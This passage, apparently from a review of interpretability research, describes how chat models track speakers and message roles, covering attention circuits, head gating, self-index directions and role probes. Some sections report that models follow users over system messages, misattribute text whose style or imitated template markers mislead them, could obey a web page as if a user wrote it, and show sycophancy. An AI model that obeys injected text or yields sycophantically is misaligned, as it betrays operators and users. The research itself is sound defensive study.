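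The researchers first patched the direct path from every head to the logits. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large positive effect. These heads, called name movers, gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names, the researchers computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lowered the score of whichever name they attended to.

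Path patching was then used to find out why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Patching into their queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to the first. Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. They transmit which name occurs twice and where it first occurred, and the position matters more. Patching into the values of these four heads identified earlier heads that detect the repetition. Two of these attend from the second "John" to the first, and two others are induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads in earlier layers.

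The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything else in the attention layers with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the original score. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared the two scores. The scores stayed close for randomly chosen sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original score. The circuit accounts for most of the behaviour in the normal model but is incomplete. The study also left the MLP layers untouched, and removing all but the first made the task impossible.

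Researchers still use the indirect object identification task, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), but the circuit describes only how GPT-2 small performs it. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), a model with one layer and two heads learned a symbolic version of the task perfectly.

A path-patching study needs randomly chosen sending heads as a control, because a route that carries one head's effect may also carry the effects of many others. In Gemma-2-2b, Gupta and colleagues tested whether the heads that attend to the suggested letter act through a second group of heads, which changes the answer. They do, but the second group also passed on the effect of three random heads from the same layers, so the route alone was not evidence of a dedicated connection.

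### From the copied name back to the pronoun and role tag

The head that copies "Ana" or "Ben" takes its query from the last position and its keys and values from the earlier positions. Path patching can replace each of these three inputs separately. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), which studies how a model tracks objects moved between boxes, patches queries and values in this way. It reports that 38 of the model's 672 heads are enough to recover most of the behaviour.

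The prompts with "What is my name?" and "What is your name?" are identical before the pronoun, and a token's keys and values don't depend on later text, so the keys and values at the two introductions are the same in both runs. If the head attends only to the names, the change in its output must come through its query. The researcher can patch each earlier head's contribution to that query, one at a time. If patching one earlier head's contribution moves the score from −4 to +2 through the query alone, and that head attends to "my" or "your", it probably carries the information about the pronoun.

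To explain why "my" leads to Ana and not Ben, the researcher needs the version of the exchange with swapped role labels, in which "my" leads to Ben. The keys at the names can now differ between the runs. If patching only those keys changes the answer, the residual stream at each name contains some trace of who said it. An earlier head that attends from the name to the role tag could have put it there, and the researcher can search for that head with more path patching. If patching the query changes the answer and patching the keys doesn't, the model has combined the roles with the question somewhere else. The query might then contain only a position, such as the position of the first introduction, much like the position signal in GPT-2 small.

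To test whether a head copies the user's name, a researcher can change "Ana" to "Eva" in the user's introduction and patch only the head's values from the changed prompt into the original run. If the answer becomes "Eva", the head copies whatever name it attends to. It is then probably a general retrieval head, and anything specific to conversation lies in the heads that shape its query and keys.

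*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) uses a similar method to study real pronouns. It identifies two heads in layer 23 that attend to the words an upcoming pronoun could refer to, and traces their inputs to heads that supply information about a plural group. But these pronouns refer to things mentioned in a text, not to the participants in a conversation.

### Gradient approximations

Testing every head with a separate run is slow in a large model. A gradient, the same quantity that training uses to adjust weights, shows how the score would respond to a very small change in each head's output. One backward pass gives the gradient for all heads. The estimated effect of a patch is then

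$$\Delta D\approx\left(h^{\text{my}}-h^{\text{your}}\right)\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial h}$$

with the gradient taken from the "your" run. Researchers call this attribution patching. It includes effects through later layers, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, but patches are often large and the softmax curves sharply. In the "Ana Silva" example, the head's weight on "Silva" was 0.93. If a patch lowers the head's attention score for "Silva" from 4 to 0, all five positions have equal scores and the weight falls to 0.2, a change of −0.73. The gradient estimate is only −0.25, because the softmax is nearly flat when one weight is close to 1. A gradient screen can therefore underrate heads that control where another head attends. Running real patches on the top candidates will remove false alarms but won't recover a head that the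 screen missed.

### Causal head gating

Patching needs matched prompts, and for many tasks nobody can write them. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts all the gates together so that the model predicts the right answers in a dataset. Because there is only one adjustable number per head, this takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

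An open gate is ambiguous, because the head may be useful or merely harmless. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice, with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal L(G)=-\sum\log P(y\mid x;G)-\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell h})$$

The function $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid, clipped to a finite range, and it increases as a gate opens. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the gates open and gives the fit $G^+$, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them closed and gives $G^-$. If a head matters, its gate stays closed when $\lambda$ is positive or stays open when $\lambda$ is negative.

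| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1-G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ | No change |

Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models on grammar, common-sense and mathematics questions, ten times each from different random starts. On the grammar questions, 68% to 73% of a model's heads counted as facilitating in at least one fit, but only 0.7% to 1.5% did so in all ten. The set was more consistent for mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads counted as facilitating in every fit. The researchers conclude that a model contains several sub-circuits that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. A search that finds one working set of heads may therefore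 have missed others.

A contrastive version fits gates that preserve performance on one task and destroy it on another. Nam and colleagues used it to separate instruction following from in-context learning, here meaning inferring a task from worked examples. They presented each of six simple word tasks, such as finding antonyms, either with ten examples or with an instruction and one example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth.

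When the sixth task was turning singular words into plurals, gates fitted to preserve in-context learning lowered accuracy with examples from 98% to just 92%, but lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to zero. Gates fitted to preserve instruction following instead lowered accuracy with examples to zero, but also lowered accuracy with instructions to 21%. Performance in the preserved format held up on four of the six tasks for examples and three of the six for instructions. The two abilities seem to depend on partly separate heads, and the overlap varies by task. A similar contrast between the chat and story versions of Ana and Ben could suggest which heads are involved in conversation, but gating doesn't show what a head computes.

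### Selecting heads when instructions conflict

Chat models often follow a user's request even when it conflicts with the system message. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, try to correct this without training by adjusting selected heads. They use direct logit attribution to choose the heads afresh for every prompt. One run gives the first token the model would produce, $\hat y$. For each head, they add up the contributions to the logit of $\hat y$ from the system's instruction, $\phi_{\text{sys}}$, and from the user's conflicting one, $\phi_{\text{user}}$. They select the head if

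$$\phi_{\text{user}}>\phi_{\text{sys}}+\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small threshold. In the selected heads, they multiply the value vectors of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. They compared this choice with several others on Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracy figures below are averages over four sets of prompts.

| Heads adjusted | Followed the system's instruction | Output collapsed into repetition |
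|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | Not reported |
| Selected by direct attribution | 82.0% | 0.02% |
| Selected by gradient times activation | 82.4% | 0.02% |
| All | 83.0% | 0.29% |
| Random half of all heads | 61.6% | 0.35% |
| All except those selected by direct attribution | 9.8% | 0.38% |

The last row is the strongest evidence that the selection matters, but part of the result follows from the selection rule. The token $\hat y$ usually obeys the user. In many of the unselected heads, the system's instruction adds at least as much to the score of $\hat y$ as the user's does, so amplifying the system's instruction there can make the wrong token even more likely. The random half should contain about half of the selected heads, so its middling result is also expected. Results can also vary greatly between random sets. When Das steered Ultravox with five random sets of 29 heads, matched by layer,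 success ranged from 0.8% to 65%.

Adjusting all heads worked slightly better than adjusting only selected ones, so the main benefit of selection is fewer broken outputs. The gradient score, which estimates the effect of setting a head's contribution to zero, did about as well as direct attribution. In this task, the indirect effects that direct attribution ignores apparently made little difference to which heads were selected.

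The rule compares two stretches of text that the researchers have marked, and it also works when both are in the user's message, so the selected heads aren't necessarily specific to the system or user role. In one such test, the message contained conflicting demands from figures of high and low authority, such as a CEO and an intern. Adjusting the heads against the higher-authority demand cut compliance with it from 42% to 15%. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether these heads form a stable circuit for role priority.

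### Heads for speakers, pronouns and addressees

A search of preprints found no study that identifies heads for tracking message roles, the reference of "I" and "you", or the addressee in a chat model. The closest result comes from Das, who also looked for speaker-tracking heads in text-only chat models. These models received six transcribed passages labelled "Segment 1" to "Segment 6" and a question about one of them. Das selected the hundred most selective heads and used those in the same positions to steer the related audio models. This shifted the description to the chosen speaker in 81% to 95% of trials, compared with 13% to 45% for random heads, which suggests that the same heads are used for written and spoken material. But the question referred to a numbered segment, so the heads may track any labelled passage, whether or not it has a speaker.

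*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the output of each head in Gemma-3 to detect sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user, in real dialogue. The 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue. They may have done so because the user's objection would be there, or because it is the most recent text.

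The heads that Gupta and colleagues identified seem largely insensitive to who is speaking. The same few heads account for most of the effect whether the misleading hint is a remark by the user or a false earlier answer attributed to the model. None of these studies selected heads by changing the role tag while keeping the words fixed, which is the comparison that would separate the speaker's role from the content of the message.

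## The view that models mark internally who wrote each message

Li and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that chat models mark their own messages internally. They changed the role tag while keeping the words fixed in 25 open-weight chat models from 14 developers. However, they looked for directions in the residual stream, not for attention heads.

They distinguish two levels. A self-index is a difference in the internal states that marks a message as the model's own. Self-reference is the ability to recognise such a message, for example by answering correctly when a user asks who wrote it. Biology offers a loose parallel: a singing cricket suppresses its response to its own chirps, but few animals recognise themselves in a mirror. The researchers model the internal state at each token and layer as a sum, with an extra term when the message is the model's own and not an external one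 (from the user or the system):

$$h_{\text{own}}\approx c+u+\varepsilon,\qquad h_{\text{external}}\approx c+\varepsilon'$$

Here $c$ holds the content, $u$ is the self-index, and $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are everything else. If a later component takes the dot product of the state with a vector $w$, the result depends on authorship when $w\cdot u$ is large and hardly at all when $w\cdot u$ is near zero. A model could therefore have the mark and never use it.

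### One text in three roles

The test texts are 150 neutral descriptions of 49 to 65 tokens each, such as an account of three entries on a ledger page. None contains "I", "you", a role name or an instruction. The researchers put each text into an assistant, a user or a system message using the model's own chat template. They then add a user message with either a question about who wrote the text or a neutral request to respond. The three versions differ only in the header of the message containing the text and in any formatting that the template adds to assistant messages.

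The researchers wrote all the texts, so a message counts as the model's own only because of the role assigned to it. They used half of the texts to fit directions and the other half, which was worded differently, to test those directions.

In the main version, the message opens the conversation, which is unusual for an assistant message. The researchers also tested 17 models in a more natural order, where the message answers a user's request.

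### The distance ratio

Let $D_{US}$ be the Euclidean distance between the user and system versions of a text at one layer, and define $D_{AU}$ and $D_{AS}$ in the same way for the assistant version. The distance ratio for the assistant role is

$$R_A=\frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU}+D_{AS})/2}$$

Suppose the user and system versions are 2 apart, and the assistant version is 5 from the user version and 4 from the system version. Then $R_A=2/4.5$, about 0.44, $R_U=4/3.5$, about 1.14, and $R_S=5/3$, about 1.67. The assistant version has the lowest ratio, so it is the one that stands apart.

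A layer carries the self-index if the assistant role has the lowest ratio for at least 60 of the 75 test texts (80%). The researchers check this both on the message, averaged over its tokens, and at the last token of the prompt, where the reply begins. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of its depth passes in either place.

From the formula, $R_A$ is the smallest ratio exactly when $D_{US}$ is the smallest distance. The rule therefore tests whether the user and system versions are the closest pair, but not how much closer they are. If the three roles were interchangeable, about a third of models would still pass, so a count of models that pass is weak evidence on its own.

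Other measurements do show the size of the effect. The researchers put the same message in different roles and compared the model's next-token probabilities along it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They divided the divergence between the assistant and external versions by the divergence between the two external versions. The median ratio was 0.46 in models with neither level, 1.3 in models with only a self-index, and 5.1 in models that recognise their own messages.

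For small differences in the last layer, theory predicts a ratio of about $1/R_A^2$, or 5 in the worked example. Ranking the 25 models by the measured ratio gives nearly the same order as ranking them by $1/R_A^2$, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Some agreement is unsurprising, because both quantities come from the same internal difference.

The mark also lasts through the message. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between assistant and external versions kept 99% of its size from the first third of the message to the last, while the difference between user and system versions kept 50%. For comparison, changing one ordinary word in a sentence before the text, such as "hospital" to "school", produced a difference that kept 39%.

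### Which models recognise their own messages

Thirteen of the 25 models have a self-index. A model counts as recognising its own messages if it answers "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for user or system messages, whichever of those two gives the higher rate. Seven models do so: Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-5.3-Flash, EXAONE-4.0.1-32B and MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B. All seven have the self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this would be

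$$\binom{13}{7}\bigg/\binom{25}{7}=\frac{1{,}716}{480{,}700}\approx0.004$$

The calculation treats the seven models as independent, which slightly overstates the strength of the result, because two are gpt-oss models and two are Qwen3.8 models. The seven also vary widely. After reasoning, gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97% of its own messages and for none of the others, while EXAONE did so for 17% of its own and up to 5% of the others. The pattern holds for any margin of 8 points or more, but it would fail with a looser rule because Moonlight-16B, which has no self-index, answered "you" about 7 points more often for assistant messages.

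Reasoning before the answer didn't make up for a missing index. Eight models without an index have a reasoning mode, and in that mode they answered "you" for at most 8% of their own messages.

In the natural order, five of the 17 models recognised their own messages, and again all of them had a self-index. But the classification of individual models changed. Gemma-4-31B had no self-index when the message opened the conversation. When the message answered a request, the model had one at the start of its reply, in 40 of its 60 layers, and recognised its own messages. The self-index therefore depends on the conversation as well as the model.

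### Swapping eight directions per layer

To test whether the mark causes the answers, Li and colleagues ran each fitting text as an assistant message and as a user message, and subtracted one state from the other. At every layer they kept the eight directions along which the two versions differ most. If the columns of $B$ are these directions, $xB$ lists the eight coordinates of a state $x$. The edit is

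$$x\leftarrow x+(yB-xB)B^{\top}$$

where $y$ is the state at the same place when the text has the other role. Suppose one coordinate is 3 in the assistant version and 0.5 in the user version. "Removal" changes the 3 to 0.5 in an assistant message, and "installation" changes the 0.5 to 3 in a user message. Everything outside the eight directions stays as it was. The edit covers the message text, the template tokens that close it and the message that follows. It leaves the role header alone.

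The researchers ran seven configurations, each consisting of one model in one mode. In the table, 100% means the edit closed the whole gap between the rates of "you" for assistant and user messages.

| Configuration | "You", assistant / user message | Removal | Installation | Random directions, removal / installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.80 / 0.04 | 100% | 65% | 2% / 1% |
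| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.97 / 0.00 | 99% | 71% | 3% / 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 / 0.00 | 99% | 60% | −6% / 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 / 0.00 | 97% | 52% | −1% / 0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 / 0.09 | 130% | 126% | 36% / −4% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 / 0.05 | 90% | 103% | 21% / 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 / 0.00 | 100% | 9% | −2% / 0% |

Removing the direction lowered the rate of "you" to 0.07 or less in every model. The effects of random directions look larger in MiMo and EXAONE because they are measured as shares of a gap that is small in those models. In absolute terms, none of the eight random directions changed the rate by more than 0.15.

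Installation was less reliable. In GLM-5.3-Flash it closed 9% of the gap, and using 64 directions per layer raised that to 21%, so in this model the coordinates are necessary for the answer but far from sufficient. Using more directions also weakens the control, because removal along 64 random directions closed between 35% and 68% of the gap in five of the seven configurations.

The edits didn't cause general damage. Every configuration still got at least 93% of answers right when asked for the last number in the message or for the product of two numbers.

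This kind of edit has two known problems to check for. One concerns results above 100%, such as MiMo's. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of separate (orthogonal) parts of a state add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole state. A part can exceed the whole only because the rest pushes the answer back, so an effect of 126% is no better evidence than one of 100%. They also found that the excess comes largely from training a direction to have a big effect. On movie reviews, a direction trained this way moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Li and colleagues chose their directions from differences between states, a procedure that doesn't reward larger effects.

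The other problem is that an edit can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed with a toy network of three units. The first unit copies the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always zero, though the output adds twice its value. The third passes the input to the output. Suppose we patch values from a run with input 1 into a run with input 0, along the direction halfway between the first two units. Each of those units moves by 0.5, so the output changes by 2 × 0.5 = 1. This is the same change that the new input would cause, even though neither patched unit contributes to the output in a normal run.

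This error is less likely to affect the self-index directions. In the toy network, the second unit has the same value for both inputs, so a procedure that picks the directions of greatest difference would give it no weight. But real models have units that vary a little, so the error could still occur.

### The number-guessing game

The coordinates' effect on the model's answer to "Who wrote this?" might be specific to that question, so the number-guessing game tests whether they also affect its behavior when nobody asks about authorship. After a message such as "I'll be the setter. I've picked my number", the model should wait for a guess if it wrote the message and make one if the user did.

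The words are the same in both cases, so the model has to use the role to work out who "I" refers to. Swapping the role labels on the two introductions in the exchange between Ana and Ben creates the same problem.

The researchers decided in advance that a model would qualify only if, in eight unedited games, it reliably took the right role and answered a simple question about the rules. Five configurations qualified under at least one of two wordings of the system message. Each then played 100 games per condition (50 for GLM-5.3-Flash). The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model acted as the setter, for each wording.

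| Configuration | Removal (assistant message) | Installation (user message) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0 / 0 | +5 / +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | −41 / −4 | 0 / 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53 / −36 | +56 / +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | did not pass / −100 | did not pass / +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8 / 0 | +52 / +66 |

Random directions changed the share by at most 2 points. No edit moved the role the wrong way, and under each wording that a configuration passed, at least one of the two edits moved the role as predicted. The effects are large in both gpt-oss models, which is good evidence that more than one behaviour uses the same coordinates.

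The results for Qwen3.8-27B fit the account less well. Without reasoning, removal eliminated the answer "you" but changed no roles in the game. The model must have had another source of information about the role, possibly the unedited role header, which a head could still attend to directly. A mark in the message can be enough for one behaviour while another relies on the header.

### How much depends on the template

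Formatting is the most serious difficulty for this view. The template for Qwen3.8-27B places an empty reasoning block (the markers for private reasoning with nothing between them) before each assistant message, but not before user or system messages. When Li and colleagues removed the block and ran the model without reasoning, the probability of "you" for assistant messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The index remained at only nine of the 64 layers, all in the first fifth, and disappeared at the start of the reply. By the study's rule, the model then has no self-index in this mode.

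The loss was smaller with reasoning. The index remained at 51 layers on the message and 31 at the start of the reply, and the model answered "you" for 63% of its own messages, compared with 96% in the main test.

The gpt-oss template adds two tokens to an assistant message. The researchers hid these two tokens from attention at every later position and numbered the later tokens as if the two were absent. The rate of "you" fell from 0.77 to 0.61 in gpt-oss-20b and from 0.97 to 0.94 in gpt-oss-120b, and replacing the index coordinates still eliminated "you". This is the best evidence that the mark does not always depend on extra formatting. In Qwen3.8-27B, changing only the position numbers of later tokens to those they would have after a user message barely changed the probability of "you", which was 0.791 instead of 0.795.

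Two other arguments in the study are weaker than they look. One relies on phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, which have the index although their templates add no formatting, but neither model recognises its own messages. All seven models that recognise their own messages have templates that add something to assistant messages, as do 11 of the 13 models with an index. At least seven of the 12 models without an index have templates that change only the role name.

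The other argument is that installation makes a model answer "you" for a user message, which has none of the formatting. But the installed coordinates come from a run that included the formatting. They could encode "an empty reasoning block came before this text", and the model could treat that as a sign that it wrote the text. Installation shows that later components use the coordinates, but it doesn't show what produced them.

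DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B fits the same explanation. Its template adds an end marker after the assistant's text. Because later tokens can't affect earlier ones, the marker can affect the start of the reply but not the message. The model has the index at all 80 layers at the start of the reply and at none of them on the message.

Formatting also complicates a comparison between versions of Qwen. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B share the architecture of Qwen3.8-27B but lack the index, so Li and colleagues suspect that training, perhaps reinforcement learning, caused the difference. But the older models' templates also don't add the empty block. This can't explain the whole difference, because the older two answered "you" for at most 2% of their own messages after reasoning, compared with 63% for Qwen3.8-27B without the block.

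### Evidence from other models

Other studies also find that role affects how a model processes the same words. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct identical responses in an assistant turn, in a user turn and without a template. They measured the entropy of its next-token predictions,

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

which is low when the model is confident. Entropy was lower in the assistant turn than in the user turn. It was lower still if the model had generated the response itself, a distinction that the self-index study doesn't test. In the base model, formatting had only a modest effect, and the model's own text had no special status.

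*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes earlier work by Ackerman and Panickssery, who found a vector in late layers that influences whether a model claims to have written a text. According to G. and Lindsey, the vector could either create or suppress this claim in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

But a model can also judge authorship without looking up a mark. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and describe it, then to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. After the model had answered freely, they replaced the attention keys and values at the user's tokens with those from a request to describe haggis. The model then reported that someone else had written its own opening. They could produce this error for all eight subjects they tried. The model apparently compares what it wrote with what the user's request led it to plan, and does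 so only when it has to judge authorship.

That question differs from "Who wrote the message before this?", so the result doesn't contradict the self-index. But it means that correct answers about authorship don't prove that the model internally marks who wrote each message.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) compared a model speaking as the assistant, as a role-play persona and as a character in a story, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express an internal state as a small set of active features. Personas kept a core of features associated with the assistant, while story characters lacked it. This supports a difference between the assistant and other speakers, but the three settings also call for different kinds of writing, so some of the features may respond to style.

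Models' behaviour also gives this view indirect support. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct if someone else presented them, with an average failure rate of 64.5%. An internal mark could cause this, but *Self-Correction Bench* favours a simpler explanation, that training data rarely contain corrections of one's own mistakes. Inserting a word that signals a correction reduced these failures by 89.3% on average.

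The clearest evidence against this view comes from *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026), a study of Qwen3-32B. In the conversations it used, the user and the assistant took turns describing invented characters, each with a trait such as patience or bravery. Bogdan and Lindsey trained a probe that could find several different encodings of these traits in a model state. If the model organized information by source, the probe should have found one encoding for the user's characters and another for the assistant's. Instead, it found encodings that were relative to the current speaker. One covered earlier characters described by the same speaker as the current turn, whether that was the user or the assistant. The results were the same when the user and the assistant described themselves.

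Such a scheme could still solve the Ana and Ben example. When Ana asks "What is my name?", the model could find the answer in an earlier message from the current speaker, without a permanent "user" label. The two studies are compatible, because one probes facts about characters and the other compares whole messages, and because Qwen3-32B was not among the 25 models. But the finding counts against the idea that every model attaches a fixed speaker label to everything it stores.

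### From directions to attention heads

A direction is a pattern in the residual stream, and many heads and MLP layers may contribute to it. Li and colleagues don't identify those components, but they narrow the search by restricting the edits to certain positions or layers in Qwen3.8-27B and the two gpt-oss models. The edits had the most effect at the tokens that close a message and in the first two-thirds of the layers.

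Edelman and colleagues built a circuit by hand in which an attention head retrieves the speaker from the role word at the start of a message. A search in these models could instead begin with heads that attend to the closing tokens. To find the heads that write the mark, a researcher could change only the role header, patch one head's output at a time, and measure how far the eight coordinates move.

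Even finding the complete circuit for the self-index wouldn't explain how models distinguish other roles. The index separates the model's own messages from external ones but does much less to separate the user from the system. In models with self-reference, the next-token divergence between user and system messages was 2.4 times that from changing one ordinary word, compared with 1.2 times in models with only an index. The study didn't test tool messages or the model's private reasoning. A model could therefore have a strong self-index and still obey a web page as if the user had written it.

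The main test found no index in 12 of the 25 models, including Gemma-4-31B and Seed-OSS-36B. All 12 are chat models, so a model can evidently hold a conversation without a mark that passes this test. Some of these models may represent the speaker at positions the study didn't cover, or read the role header only when needed. They may also rely on the style and layout of the text.

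## The view that models guess the speaker from style and layout

Suppose Ana, the user in a chat, types "Hello! How can I help you today?" The role tag marks the message as hers, but assistants write this sentence constantly and users hardly ever do. Ye and colleagues argue that models identify the source of a text mainly from how it sounds, so a model would tend to process Ana's message as its own. Edelman and colleagues hold that models use both the content of a message and the layout around it, in proportions that vary by model.

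In ordinary conversations these cues nearly always indicate the same speaker. A model that relied on any one of them would predict its training data about equally well, so training does little to push it towards the exact rule. Edelman and colleagues therefore treat mistakes about the speaker as a failure to generalise beyond the training data. To find out which cue a model uses, researchers need conversations in which the cues indicate different speakers.

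### How a role probe works

Ye and colleagues put the same 250 web passages, each 1,024 tokens long, under all five role tags so that a classifier could learn only the effect of the tag on a model's internal states.

A model could still infer the role from the position of the text. In some chat templates, the assistant's answer follows a block of private reasoning, which moves the answer further from the start. The researchers filled that block with random text and put matching filler before the tags of the other roles.

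They then trained one probe per layer. If $h_t$ is the residual stream at token $t$, the probe gives role $r$ the probability

$$P(r\mid h_t)=\frac{e^{w_r\cdot h_t+b_r}}{\sum_{r'}e^{w_{r'}\cdot h_t+b_{r'}}}$$

where training sets the weights $w_r$ and the constants $b_r$. Only tokens from the passage count, because the tokens of the tag itself would make the task trivial. Ye and colleagues call the probability of "user" a token's Userness. Toolness and Assistantness work the same way, and CoTness is the probability that the token belongs to the model's private reasoning, or chain of thought.

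They kept a probe only if it classified unseen web text accurately and recognised the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, which it had not been trained on.

### Style against the tag

The first test was a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. Ye and colleagues ran it with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for its original role.

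| Original text | Score | Correct tags | No tags | User tags throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's questions | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant's answers | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The reasoning scored 85% for CoTness and only 2% for Userness. If the tag determined the scores, the reasoning and the answers should have scored close to zero in the last column.

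One conversation is a small sample, so the researchers repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations from two public collections. They kept the human messages but had each model write its own replies. They compared the correct tags with a version that put everything inside tool tags. These are the scores for the users' text:

| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, user tags | Toolness, tool tags |
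|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

The assistants' text resisted the wrong tag even more, with Assistantness between 85% and 98% inside tool tags.

The tag does have an effect, though. In every model, tool tags lowered Userness and raised Toolness. The calculation that separated the pronoun from the bias in the exchange between Ana and Ben gives a rough idea of the proportions. Let $s$ be the effect of the style and $t$ the effect of the tag on the log of the ratio between Userness and Toolness:

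$$\log\frac{P(\text{user})}{P(\text{tool})}=\begin{cases}s+t & \text{with user tags}\\ s-t & \text{with tool tags}\end{cases}$$

For Qwen3-30B-A3B the two values are $\log(83.6/4.1)\approx3.0$ and $\log(75.7/19.5)\approx1.4$, so $s\approx2.2$ and $t\approx0.8$. For gpt-oss-120b, $s\approx2.6$ and $t\approx0.5$. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from averages over many tokens and because $s$ also includes any general tendency of the probe to predict "user". The tag appears to shift the score in the right direction, and style appears to have an effect roughly three to five times as large.

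Ye and colleagues found the same pattern from the early layers onward. Text without tags often scored between the correctly and the wrongly tagged versions, as we would expect if the tag adds a small offset to a larger effect of style.

A stylistic cue can be as small as a missing space. In the gpt-oss template, private reasoning begins directly after a marker, so the token for an opening "The" lacks the usual leading space. That token strongly raises CoTness, while the ordinary "The" with a space doesn't. In a set of reasoning-style texts, replacing "The user" lowered average CoTness from 79% to 65%, and rewriting the clipped fragments as normal sentences lowered it to 42%.

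Position was the main cue for the system role. The probability of "system" fell steadily with distance from the start of the input, and inserting system tags made no difference. This matches the behavior of the fine-tuned Llama model that learned to obey whatever came first.

### Separating content from layout: "Who Said What"

Edelman and colleagues measured the same confusion by asking models directly. Their "Who Said What" test gives a model a conversation and picks a few words that occur together only once in it. The test asks the model whether the message containing those words was a tool result, and compares the logits of "Yes" and "No".

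In one version, the content is misleading but nothing in the text imitates the template. The researchers take real conversations between users, assistants and tools, and merge several consecutive messages into one. They then ask about words in the middle of the merged message that originally came from a different role than its tag gives.

In the other version, the layout is misleading because some messages contain ordinary text that resembles the template's markers. Random web text fills every message, so the content is also unrelated to the sender. A model that identifies the sender only from the special tokens would answer correctly in both versions.

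Few models seem to follow that exact rule. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely made mistakes with misleading content but failed with misleading layout. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with misleading layout. The open-weight Qwen3.5-27B got every question wrong in both versions.

These results support the claim that models mix the cues differently, but they don't measure the mixture precisely. For the layout version, Edelman and colleagues tried several imitations and used the most effective one for each model, so the two error rates aren't directly comparable. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. The researchers therefore doubt that the tradeoff between the two weaknesses is as neat as their results suggest.

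*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) also found differences in behaviour between model families. The study gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, keeping the wording fixed while varying each instruction's position, chat role and written label. Qwen 3 models mostly followed the later message. The gpt-oss models, when they acted on an instruction, mostly followed the message in the developer role, which their template uses for an operator's instructions. Qwen 3.5 models fell in between.

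The role did affect behaviour, but not always as its designers intended. When choosing a tool or a place to write a file, models followed an operator's opening instruction over a competing one less often if it came in the system or developer role than if it came as a labelled user message. The difference was 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model Laddha and colleagues tested. This is weaker evidence about role tracking than answers to a direct question, because a model can correctly identify the source of an instruction and still follow a different one.

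### A two-layer model, stage by stage

To see how training could produce these mixtures, Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on artificial conversations between a user, a tool and an assistant. User and tool messages draw their tokens from two different random distributions. Assistant messages use one distribution for replies to a user and another for replies to a tool. To predict a reply well, the model therefore has to determine whether the previous message came from a user or a tool. It can use that message's tokens or the role word in front of them.

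Training had three stages:

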